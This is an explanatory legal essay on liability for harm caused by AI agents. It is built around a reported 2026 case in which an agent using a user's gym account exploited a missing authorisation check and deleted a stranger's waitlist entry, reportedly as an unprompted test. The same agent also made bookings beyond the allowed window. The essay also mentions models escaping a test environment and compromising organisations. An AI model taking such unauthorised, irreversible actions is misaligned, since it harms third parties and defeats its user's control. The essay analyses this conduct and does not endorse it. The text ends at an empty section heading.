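# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent harms a third party: the August 2026 gym booking case

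## What happened in the gym booking case, and who was involved

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a Melbourne man's AI assistant had found a flaw in his gym's booking software and used it to remove another customer from the waitlist for a class. The man had asked the assistant for help with bookings. When he told it to put the other customer back, it could not. The ABC called the episode possibly the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia, and dozens of news outlets repeated the story within a day.

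The assistant was an AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as sending requests to websites. Lawyers use "agent" to mean a person who has authority to act for another person, the principal. An AI agent is not a person in law, so when it harms a stranger, any remedy has to come from the people and businesses involved. In the gym case, those are the man who set the task, the makers of the AI model and of the agent software, the company behind the booking software, and the gym. The loss was small, one place in a queue for an exercise class, but the same question of who is responsible would arise if an agent had cancelled a stranger's medical appointment.

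### The order of events

The user was Andrew Bird, whom Fox News identified as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian software company. Early in 2026 he began experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to tools, accounts and websites. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, and Bird chose Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Popular classes at his gym filled up fast. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on Affinda's website, that he had grown tired of refreshing the page and gave the agent permission to book for him.

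The agent booked classes. It also discovered that the software would accept bookings further ahead than the gym allowed, and it made some, apparently without anyone asking it to.

Bird was later fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the person in first place and that the cancellation "actually went through". Everyone behind that person moved up one place, which took Bird from fourth to third. He did not reach the top of the list or get into the class.

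Bird told the agent to reverse the removal. At 8.48 that evening it replied over WhatsApp that it could not, and that the other person would have to rejoin the waitlist at the back. Bird then had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw to the company that makes and runs the booking software, and he approved the draft. As far as The Next Web could tell, nobody contacted the person who had lost the place.

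### The missing check

When a gym-goer taps "book" in an app, the app sends a message to the vendor's server. The message names an operation (book, join the waitlist, cancel), identifies the class or entry it applies to, and includes a token showing which account is logged in. The set of messages the server accepts is called its application programming interface, or API. A person using the app can send only the messages its buttons allow, but an AI agent with access to an account, like any other program, can write its own messages, including ones the buttons would never produce.

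Before acting on a message, a well-built server therefore checks which account sent it, and then whether that account is allowed to take the requested action on that particular record. The second check is called the authorisation check, and it is needed even when the sender's identity has been confirmed. A hotel guest with a valid key card, for example, should still not be able to open the room next door.

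According to the agent's report to Bird, the vendor's system checked authorisation for bookings and waitlist additions, but not for cancellations. When the agent tried to make a booking for another user or add one to a waitlist, the server replied "403 Forbidden", the standard web response for a refused request. But the server did not check whether the account requesting a cancellation owned the entry, so it treated a request from Bird's account to delete a stranger's place the same as a request to delete his own. The Next Web describes this as an ordinary gap, of the kind a developer leaves after thinking hard about who can book a place but never about whose place can be cancelled.

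This also explains why the repair failed. The API had no undo function, so to restore the stranger, the agent would have had to add that person to the waitlist from Bird's account, which the server correctly forbade. The fault that allowed the original damage was in a different part of the software. Even if the request had succeeded, it would have put the person at the end of the waitlist.

Staff at the vendor or the gym could presumably have restored the entry by hand if someone had told them in time whose it was. The agent had the removed person's user identifier and gave it to Bird, so the booking software must have exposed it to his account in some form. Press accounts describe Bird's email as a report of the vulnerability but leave open whether it also asked the vendor to restore the entry. That detail would matter in a dispute over who could have limited the loss.

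The early bookings came from a different weakness, since they concerned dates and involved nobody else's record. Fox News reported only that the software failed to enforce some of its restrictions. One common cause is that the app's calendar hides later dates while the server accepts any date it receives. Conduction's *This is going to hurt part 4*, a company blog post about AI and security, points out that the reporting does not cover whether the vendor has since repaired either fault.

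### What rests on the user's word

Nearly all of this account comes from one man, Bird, and his chat messages. He told his story to the ABC, and most other outlets retold the ABC's version, so the number of articles overstates the number of witnesses. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two reports as its basis: Bird's post and the ABC story. The vendor could confirm or refute the account from its server records, but it told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Anthropic did not answer the ABC's request for comment.

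Another weakness of the technical diagnosis is that it came from the agent itself, and language models sometimes misdescribe what they have done. The agent's description is specific and consistent, and a check missing from one of three operations is a plausible bug, but that is not confirmation from someone who has seen the code.

Some readers doubted the story outright. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, whose writer took Bird's claims with "a huge grain of salt" because he sells AI products to businesses. A story about a very capable agent can serve as advertising for agents. Bonk (2026) raised that possibility too in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, and kept "reportedly" in the headline. Bird has since deleted his post and declined an interview with the BBC. Neither is strong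 evidence either way, because he had good reason to go quiet after the world's press called his anecdote a cyber attack, whether it was true or embellished. The story also doesn't flatter him, since he admits that software under his control damaged a stranger's position.

Little is therefore firmly established beyond the facts that Bird published an account, the ABC reported it along with messages between him and the agent, and the vendor did not publicly deny it. Legal analysis is still possible, because courts often decide whether a claim could succeed by assuming that the alleged facts are true, and the gym case can be treated the same way. But the reports contradict each other on several points, and the legal answer depends on some of them.

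Sources disagree about when the incident happened. The AI Incident Database gives 30 April 2026, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* places it in August. April looks more likely, since the story became news in August and PBS may have merged the two dates. The date affects what a user could have foreseen. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had compromised three organisations. Someone who used an agent on a website in August could have read these warnings, which did not exist in April.

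Reports differ on how far ahead the agent booked. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) and Information Age say months beyond the normal limit, while Fox News and PBS say "several weeks" and Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* also says weeks. This discrepancy makes little legal difference. Whether Bird kept the bookings would matter more, because each took a place that another member could have had.

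It is also somewhat uncertain which model the agent used. Bird named Opus 4.6, a version of Claude, and Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, attributes the agent's message to the same version. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the precise model had not been specified and that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to behave like this. He has an interest in saying so because it shifts attention from his software to the user's choice of model. Still, the version matters because Claude is a family of models, and a claim that a product was defective has to be about a particular product.

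### Why it matters whether the question came first

The most important disagreement is whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Bird asked about moving up. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the entry unprompted, while testing what it could do, before Bird asked. Information Age, Fox News and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* put the removal after the question.

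The agent told Bird that he had "already" moved from fourth to third, so the removal came before that message. It may still have come after the question, because an agent can receive a question, send a few trial requests to a server and report back within a minute or two. Timestamps would show the order, and they may be in OpenClaw's records on Bird's computer or in the vendor's server logs. A party to a lawsuit could ask the court to order the production of both.

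If the removal came first, nothing Bird said about the waitlist can have caused it. The complaint against him would then be only that he gave an agent access to his gym account and left it to work unsupervised, perhaps after learning that it had booked beyond the permitted window. More of the explanation would have to come from the model and the agent software, since nothing he said would explain what the agent did.

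If Bird asked first, his question led to the removal, and a court would have to decide what the question meant. "Can you move me to the top?" may have been a request for information about what the gym permits, or an instruction to move him up the list by any means that worked. Security researcher Florian Roth has argued that Bird pointed the agent at the exploit. On either reading of the question, Bird did not ask the agent to delete anyone.

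The order of events could be decisive for a criminal charge. Serious offences usually depend on what the accused knew or intended at the time of the act, and Bird could not have intended the removal because he learned of it only afterwards. But a person can be careless well before the harm occurs, by setting up a risky arrangement and leaving it unattended.

### The parties, and two kinds of liability

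Bird, the user, chose the software and the model, supplied the account and set the task. Anthropic trained the model and supplies it as a service, but does not make OpenClaw. It had cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April because of what their use cost to run, so the terms on which Bird was using Claude could also depend on the exact date of the incident. OpenClaw comes from Steinberger and is open source, so anyone may copy, run and alter the code. That makes it harder to hold "the maker of the agent software" responsible than a company that sells a finished product to a customer.

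The booking vendor and the gym are separate businesses. The vendor wrote the API and left out the check, and the gym uses the vendor's software to sell classes to its members. Press accounts often treat the two as one. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026), for instance, located the fault in "the gym's own booking software". The distinction matters because the gym deals with the person who lost the place, but a gym that licenses its software probably cannot inspect or repair the code. Bird described the vendor as a major software provider. The accounts in The Next Web, Information Age and Fox News name neither business.

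The removed gym-goer is anonymous and may well still be unaware of the incident. A claim may therefore depend on the vendor or the gym telling this customer what went wrong.

The removal could lead to civil liability, criminal liability, both or neither. Civil liability is owed to the injured person, who sues and must show that their account of the facts is more likely than not to be true. If they succeed, they usually receive compensation. Outside contract, the civil wrongs for which courts award compensation are called torts. The most common is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care where the law requires it. Criminal liability is owed to the state. Police investigate, and a prosecutor brings the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can bring a fine or imprisonment. Some regulators can also sue a business for a financial penalty without prosecuting it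 for a crime.

Much of the coverage mixed up criminal liability and negligence. Tiarsmith's headline described a cyberattack by the assistant, but the article found no criminal intent. If that is right, it probably rules out any offence that requires intent. It does not rule out negligence, which doesn't require an intent to harm.

On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the case. ASD (2026) treated it as an example of specification gaming, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. The notice advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. It advised organisations to scan their software for vulnerabilities. It took the facts from the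 ABC's report, named no company and did not address liability. The OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents also logged the case. Its AI-written entry, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

### Who the press thought might be liable

Commentators blamed several factors. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, said that AI had found the hole faster than a person would but had not created it. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, drew a lesson for small businesses, many of which have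 similar gaps in their own systems. These explanations concern causes, and causation alone does not establish legal responsibility. Bird's question, the model's behaviour and the missing check may all have been necessary for the removal, but a court could still hold only one of the people behind them responsible, or none.

Hayden Delaney, a technology and privacy partner at the Australian law firm Thomsons, came closest to giving a legal answer. According to The Next Web, he started from the point that software is not a legal person and that only a legal person can be liable. He named four parties who might be liable: the person who gave the agent its task, the designer of the agent software, the company that developed the model, and the operator of the vulnerable system. In the gym case, that operator could be the vendor, the gym or both. The AI Incident Database has a narrower list. It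 names Anthropic and Steinberger as alleged developers and Bird as the person who deployed the system, but it mentions the booking software only as a technology, without naming a company behind it.

Delaney said existing rules could apply to a person who acted recklessly, meaning that they knowingly took a substantial and unjustifiable risk, or to a business that supplied a defective service. The outcome would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks the people involved could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place "in trade or commerce". Much of Australian consumer law applies only to such conduct, and the phrase fits a software vendor far more easily than a man booking a Pilates class. Delaney would not commit himself further, and called the subject "the unknown area of liability in Australia".

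## Whose act it is when software acts on its own

Delaney's starting point, that only a legal person can be liable, is not in serious dispute. A legal person is one that can own property, make contracts and appear in court as a party. Human beings and companies qualify, but an AI agent does not. It owns nothing with which to pay compensation, and a court cannot summon it. The removed gym-goer would therefore have to connect the cancellation to a person or company, a step lawyers call attribution, and then show that this person or company had committed a wrong. Attribution alone does not establish liability, though people often treat it as if it did.

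Since companies are legal persons without being human, some scholars have proposed a similar status for AI. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders. Corporations, Hindu idols, waqfs (Islamic endowments) and rivers each had someone the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them. Making Bird's assistant a legal person would only have given the gym-goer a defendant with no money. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of status from that of attribution, and argue that attribution can achieve the practical results people want from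 personhood.

Courts have had few chances to decide whose act it is when an AI agent acts on its own, since legal cases involving AI agents were still limited in July, according to a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Courts might draw on older law and treat an AI agent as a tool someone uses, a legal agent with authority to act for someone, or something like an employee.

### A tool in someone's hands

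If the agent is a tool, only people and companies can be treated as having acted. *Machines Without Principals*, an American law review article, takes this view of machines that still depend on human planning. Under its approach, any person or company that helped plan how such a machine makes decisions is potentially responsible for its wrongful acts. The article adds that fully autonomous machines may be quite different. The agent moved some way toward full autonomy when it tested a flaw on a stranger's booking without instructions, though it was still using Bird's login on a job he had given it.

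"Tool" can mean two things, with different results. On a strict reading, whatever the tool does is the user's own act, so a court would treat Bird as if he had typed the cancellation request himself. On a looser reading, Bird's act is only what he did himself, which was to install the software, connect it to his account, give it a task and leave it running. The difference is like that between a driver who steers into a fence and one who hits it because the brakes of a well-maintained car fail without warning. The second driver has probably not been careless.

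The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, comes close to the looser reading. Its commentary describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. The user is therefore liable for a program to the same extent as for a car or a ladder, which usually means liable for carelessness.

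The best-known decision about a company disowning its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website,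 and it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

After rejecting the argument, Rivers still had to find the elements of negligent misrepresentation, a long-established tort, to hold Air Canada liable. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at short notice for the full fare. The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

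If a court applied *Moffatt* to the waitlist, Bird could not argue that the agent is responsible for its own acts. Little else in the decision helps the removed gym-goer, who was not Bird's customer and did not rely on anything that he or his software said. The decision also carries limited weight, because an employee represented the airline, which gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not explain why the airline should not be liable. A court in Victoria could find the reasoning persuasive, but would not have to follow it.

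California has put the same point into a statute, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which was passed as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). An agent built from Claude and OpenClaw easily fits that definition.

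Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, meaning one that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. The defendant can also offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature records that senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affects. AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so the plaintiff still needs an existing ground, such as California's general rule, cited in the same analysis, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

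If the gym case had arisen in California, Bird could not have defended himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. He could have argued that no reasonable person would expect a booking assistant to delete a stranger's place, or that the vendor was at fault for leaving out the authorisation check. But arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did is similar to arguing that it acted on its own, and a defendant's lawyer will present the barred argument as the permitted one whenever possible. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The bar would not apply to the vendor, because it neither developed nor used the AI that removed the gym-goer.

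The law's text leaves causation open to argument and covers users as well as developers, though some short summaries suggest otherwise. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the law as barring any argument that the AI itself caused the harm, and Baker McKenzie's notice mentions only developers. The law does not bind a Victorian court, but the argument it bars would probably fail there too, because a tool's independence has never been a complete answer to a claim that someone used it carelessly.

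### A legal agent

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) sets out the Restatement's definition of agency, in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Software cannot consent, so it cannot be an agent under this definition. The American Law Institute also excludes computer programs by requiring that an agent be a person. The rules further assume that an agent has something to lose. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions may forfeit pay or become personally liable for a deal, but neither consequence affects a program.

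Courts may still borrow from agency law. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, expects them to ask whether the company or individual that deployed an AI agent authorised its conduct. The firm cites a case about Workday's hiring software, in which a court let discrimination claims go ahead on an agency theory. That ruling is less radical than it looks, because it exposed Workday itself to direct liability, and a company can ordinarily be a legal agent.

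A court would first look for actual authority, meaning what the principal really allowed. This authority may be express or implied. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although another courier charges $100 and the post office $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to use FedEx, even though the boss never mentioned it, because a reasonable person in that position would have believed that the boss agreed. If the assistant could not reasonably have believed this, there would be no actual authority.

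ASD wrote in its notice on the case that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal, so the software had no express authority for it, but may have had implied authority. Suppose Bird had given his gym login to a human assistant and asked whether she could move him to the top of the waitlist. She might have rung the front desk or watched for cancellations. She could hardly have believed that he wanted her to delete the person in first place, let alone as an experiment. Schneier (2026) treats the case in *AI Genie in the Wild* as a real example of what he calls AI genies. Shafiabady explained in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* that such software readily pursues a goal "using methods the user never anticipated". The requirement of reasonable belief exists to stop human agents from doing that in the principal's name.

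One argument for implied authority is that, in the version of events Schneier quotes, the agent had already told Bird it could book classes weeks beyond the limit before he asked about the waitlist. An assistant whose boss hears about one broken rule and doesn't object may conclude that he doesn't care much about rules. But the booking window restricted only how far ahead Bird could book for himself, and ignoring it didn't suggest that he would approve of interfering with a stranger's entry. The case for implied authority is even weaker if the agent cancelled the entry before he asked anything, as The Next Web reported.

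Apparent authority arises when a principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, even if it has none. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the idea to customer-service chatbots. In her example, a small British business's chatbot, after about an hour of persuasion, gave a customer a code for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that a business which presents a chatbot as its official channel should generally honour the chatbot's promises, since customers cannot tell which ones are authorised.

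Bird did nothing to create apparent authority over the waitlist. He never gave the gym or the vendor reason to think that he could cancel other people's places, and the server accepted the request because it made no check. The removed gym-goer never dealt with the agent, so it could not have misled them. Apparent authority would help the gym more in a dispute over the classes that the agent booked, because those requests came through Bird's account and looked like his.

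That leaves ratification, which is approval after the event. A person who adopts what someone else has done on their behalf becomes responsible as if they had authorised it beforehand. The approval may be in words or conduct, such as keeping a benefit the person was free to refuse, but it normally requires knowledge of the material facts. Bird knew enough to ratify the removal once the agent had explained it, but he then told the agent to reverse what it had done, which points strongly against ratification.

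Bird's request to undo the removal is good evidence that he did not adopt it, but it does not fully settle whether he ratified it. He seems to have remained in third place, so a claimant could say that he kept the benefit. He could reply that he had no real way to give it back, because leaving the waitlist would have moved up the people behind him without restoring the person who had lost the place. Ratification would be easier to argue for the early bookings, if he attended those classes knowing how the agent had got them. The request also has no bearing on whether he was careless beforehand.

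Legislatures settled long ago that automated systems can make binding contracts. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Under section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made through an automated message system is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The United Nations' trade law commission went further in a model law it adopted in 2024 as a template for national statutes. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

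Under rules like these, Bird would probably owe the fee for a class that his agent booked, whether or not he knew about the booking. He set the software up to make bookings, the gym relied on them, and it would be unfair to let him keep the convenient ones and disown the rest. The person on the waitlist had no enforceable contract with Bird, so rules about when a deal is binding do not settle that person's claim. The claim is for a wrong, and depends on whether Bird owed a duty, whether he broke it and what loss followed.

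### Something like an employee

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for many wrongs that they neither ordered nor wanted. If a driver runs someone over while making deliveries, the injured person can sue the employer, however carefully the employer chose and trained the driver. The doctrine appeals to anyone who wants to hold a user liable for an AI agent's acts, because it requires neither authority nor fault on the user's part. Australian law sets three conditions: the wrongdoer must be an employee, must have committed a wrong, and must have done so in the course of employment.

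The High Court of Australia enforced the first of these strictly in *Bird v DP*, decided in November 2024. The defendant was Paul Bird, the Catholic Bishop of Ballarat, who was sued on behalf of his diocese and has no connection to the gym case despite the shared name. DP, a pseudonym, had sued over sexual abuse by a parish priest in 1971. The Victorian courts held the diocese vicariously liable even though the priest was not its employee, because his position was close enough to employment. The High Court reversed them, holding that vicarious liability requires a relationship of employment and declining to extend it to relationships "akin to employment", as British courts have done. The majority distinguished this from responsibility for acts that a person has authorised or ratified, which does not depend on employment.

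An AI agent has no employment contract and cannot enter into one, so after *Bird v DP* a claim of vicarious liability fails at the first condition. Even in Britain, it would probably fail at the second, because vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, and software owes no duties that it could break. The easiest condition for a claimant to meet might be that the act took place in the course of the work, although it looks the hardest, since doing an assigned job in a forbidden way often still counts.

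Bird would also have been no worse off if he had asked a human friend for help. In *Scott v Davis* (2000), an aircraft owner had asked a pilot to take a boy up for a short flight, and the plane crashed. The High Court held that the owner was not vicariously liable for the pilot's negligence. A friend who borrowed Bird's login and deleted someone's booking would likewise have been liable instead of Bird, unless Bird had authorised the deletion or had himself been careless. When software deletes the booking, the person who lost it has no such friend to sue.

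### Should the law judge the people instead?

Ayres and Balkin, who teach at Yale Law School, argue that the law should close gaps of this kind by changing the standards it applies to the people behind AI.

1. Many rules, in criminal law and copyright for example, make liability depend on what the actor intended.
2. The AI programs that exist now do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
3. If courts apply those rules unchanged, people may escape liability by using AI.
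4. The law already copes with actors whose intentions are missing or hard to know, such as companies. It can ascribe an intention to them, by presuming that they meant the foreseeable results of what they did, or it can disregard intention and measure their conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care.
5. The best reason for looking into a person's actual state of mind is to protect liberty. People who fear liability for honest mistakes may hold back from lawful and valuable acts. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit will not silence it.
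6. Programs are technologies that people use on other people, so the objective standard should fall on those who design, supply and use them.

They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

The third step matters less in the gym case than it might seem, because negligence already uses an objective standard. The gap Ayres and Balkin worry about is more serious for criminal charges. The step about liberty is the weakest. A program has no freedom to lose, but Bird would be the one paying the damages, and making him liable would change what he and other users dare to do. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this objection by asking only for reasonable care from people who prompt a language model, at least in their discussion of defamation.

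Their standard is also looser than their argument suggests, since it "might be negligence, strict liability, or the highest level of care", depending on the job. In the waitlist case that choice could decide the outcome, because a careful user would not be liable under negligence but would be under strict liability, which does not require fault. The principle that AI should not lower anyone's duty also helps the gym-goer less than one would expect, at least in Australia, because after *Scott v Davis* Bird would not automatically have been liable for a human helper's mistake either.

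Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, object first to describing programs as intending consequences or exercising care, which they think encourages readers to credit software with human capacities. They concede, however, that Ayres and Balkin end up asking which humans should be responsible. They also warn that the more independence the law ascribes to software, the more readily companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. They regard Air Canada's argument as a predictable early attempt to do so.

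Desai and Riedl's alternative relies on the fact that software doesn't need incentives. An employer has to influence a human agent through pay, dismissal or the threat of a lawsuit, and the agent can still disobey. With software, developers and service providers can make the forbidden act technically impossible. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an AI agent for any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book that two pricing algorithms have driven up to $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment. They also rely on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and would add loyalty to the user and disclosure that an AI agent is acting.

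The gym case is a problem for their argument. The vendor's server behaved as they describe when it refused to let the agent add another person to the waitlist, but it accepted the cancellation. Their shopping examples work because a bank, a seller and a buyer all stand to lose from a mistaken purchase. No bank stands to lose from a mistaken waitlist cancellation, and the person who lost the place had no say in the system's design. The model's training did not prevent the removal either. They take some comfort from a study of OpenClaw in which malicious users had started all of the malicious behaviour, but if Bird's account is true, his agent caused harm that he did not intend.

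Desai and Riedl also propose that AI agents explain what they are about to do, and why, before taking any step that the user cannot reverse. If the agent had told Bird on WhatsApp that it was going to test a flaw by cancelling the first person's place, Bird could have refused. Desai and Riedl say much less about who pays when prevention fails. They suggest only that injury to a third party may fit better under product liability, the law on harm from defective products, than under agency. Ayres and Balkin take a similar view, comparing a badly designed model to a defective product. Either way, the gym-goer would be suing a person or a company over its own conduct, and would need to have lost something that a court is willing to compensate.

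## What the removed gym-goer lost, and whether the law compensates it

The removed gym-goer was first on the waitlist and never had a place in the class, although the OECD entry on the case says the agent cancelled "another user's reservation". If the gym fills vacancies in order, as waitlists normally do, being first gave that person the best chance of anyone on the list of getting in, but the position was worth nothing unless somebody dropped out.

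When the agent deleted the entry, that chance passed to other people. Whoever was second became first and gained the most. Bird gained very little, and the class was presumably just as full. The gym-goer could rejoin at the back, so they lost the difference between a chance at the front and a chance at the back, or the whole chance if they noticed too late.

### What kind of harm this is

Different kinds of harm come under different rules. Nobody in the gym case suffered a personal injury. There was no property damage in the usual sense either, since the gym-goer did not own the database that held the entry. "Loss of data" is accurate as a technical description, but the record mattered to the gym-goer only for the chance that came with it. (Product liability statutes have their own lists of the damage they cover.)

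Missing a class is also inconvenient and annoying, but negligence law doesn't normally compensate people for annoyance alone, and it restricts claims even for serious mental harm. The OECD entry says that this sort of misuse can deny other users "fair access" to classes. That is unfair, but unfairness is not in itself damage that a person can sue for in negligence.

The gym-goer's loss is closest to pure economic loss, which *Duty of care in negligence in relation to pure economic loss* (Foster, 2025) defines as financial loss that does not flow from personal injury or property damage. Even this category is a doubtful fit, because a member with unlimited classes pays the same whether or not they get in, and a member who pays by the class may keep the fee. Bird's lawyer could argue that the gym-goer lost some exercise but no money.

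### Why negligence law rarely covers lost money

A person ordinarily has no duty to take care to avoid causing others pure economic loss, even when the loss is foreseeable. The High Court of Australia restated this general rule in *Mallonland Pty Ltd v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd* (2024). For example, a driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg has to pay for the injury and the resulting lost wages, but will usually owe nothing to the thousands of people who may lose wages or sales if the driver carelessly blocks a bridge for a morning.

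The court traced the rule to the position that causing someone to lose money does not by itself infringe a right. It also noted the policy concern that liability could extend to an unpredictable number of people for unpredictable sums, because one person's lost income becomes another's lost sale. A second policy concern is that the law lets people pursue their own advantage at others' expense. A shop may cut its prices to take a rival's customers, and a gym member who refreshes the page faster may take the last place in a class.

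There are exceptions, and the leading Australian case is *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999). Apand, which had about 60 per cent of the Australian potato crisping industry, supplied seed for a trial on a South Australian farm. The seed came from an area it knew had a high risk of disease, and bacterial wilt appeared on the farm in April 1992. Western Australia refused potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of any outbreak in the previous five years. The Perre family and its companies grew potatoes two to three kilometres from the farm. The disease never reached their land, but they lost access to the market that took 79 per cent of their 1992 crop. The High Court held that Apand owed them a duty of care.

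The judges gave separate reasons and did not agree on a single test. Chief Justice Gleeson emphasised that Apand knew of an identifiable class of vulnerable people and controlled the activity that harmed them. Justice McHugh listed considerations he thought relevant in every case of this kind: whether the loss was foreseeable, whether liability would be indeterminate, whether a duty would unreasonably restrict the defendant's freedom, how vulnerable the claimant was, and what the defendant knew.

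Indeterminate liability is the easiest of these for the gym-goer to deal with. A waitlist is finite, the software records everyone on it, and deleting one entry directly harms one person. But much depends on how a court describes the class of possible claimants. If the defendant is Bird, who gave the agent access to one gym account, the class could be the other people using that booking system. It could be nearly everyone with an online account if the defendant is a company whose model can operate any website.

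Vulnerability also supports the gym-goer's claim. In *Mallonland* the court defined it as a person's inability to protect themselves from the loss, including by a contract that would shift the loss to the defendant. The gym-goer could not have known that the software lacked a check, and had no opportunity to bargain with Bird. Their contract with the gym may have given them some protection, which could weaken a claim against the vendor.

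McHugh's concern for freedom applies to people who legitimately pursue their own interests. Trying to get into a class is legitimate, but secretly deleting a rival's entry would not be if a person did it on purpose. Bird did not order the deletion, so a court would have to decide whether it was legitimate to let the agent work unsupervised. Control was also divided, since the vendor controlled the waitlist and its security, while Bird had some control over the agent and none over the list.

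The gym-goer's case is weakest on knowledge. Apand acknowledged in internal communications the need to protect growers within 20 kilometres of an affected farm. Nothing in the press accounts shows that Bird knew, before the removal, that his agent could delete other people's entries, or that the vendor knew about the missing check. The vendor knew about the flaw once it received Bird's email. If it had then left the flaw open and another agent had removed someone else, that person could have shown that the vendor actually knew of the risk.

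In *Perre*, Justice Gaudron would instead impose a duty on anyone who knows, or ought to know, that their conduct may impair another person's legal rights, if that person cannot protect themselves. "Ought to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. But the gym-goer would need a legal right to first place, and would have one only if the gym's terms promised to fill vacancies in order. Members would have no such right if the gym reserved the power to rearrange its waitlists.

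*Mallonland* suggests that a court would be cautious about finding a duty of care. Farmers had bought sorghum seed contaminated with shattercane, a related plant that spreads vigorously and is useless as a crop. The producer's carelessness caused their losses, and they could not have detected the contamination before planting. The farmers still lost the case, largely because the bags warned of impurities and said that the producer accepted no responsibility. The court also gave weight to the producer's ignorance of the contamination. The gym-goer received no such warning, but farmers with large business losses make a stronger case for a duty than someone who may have missed a gym class. A Victorian court would probably find no duty and reject the gym-goer's negligence claim.

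### Putting a price on a chance

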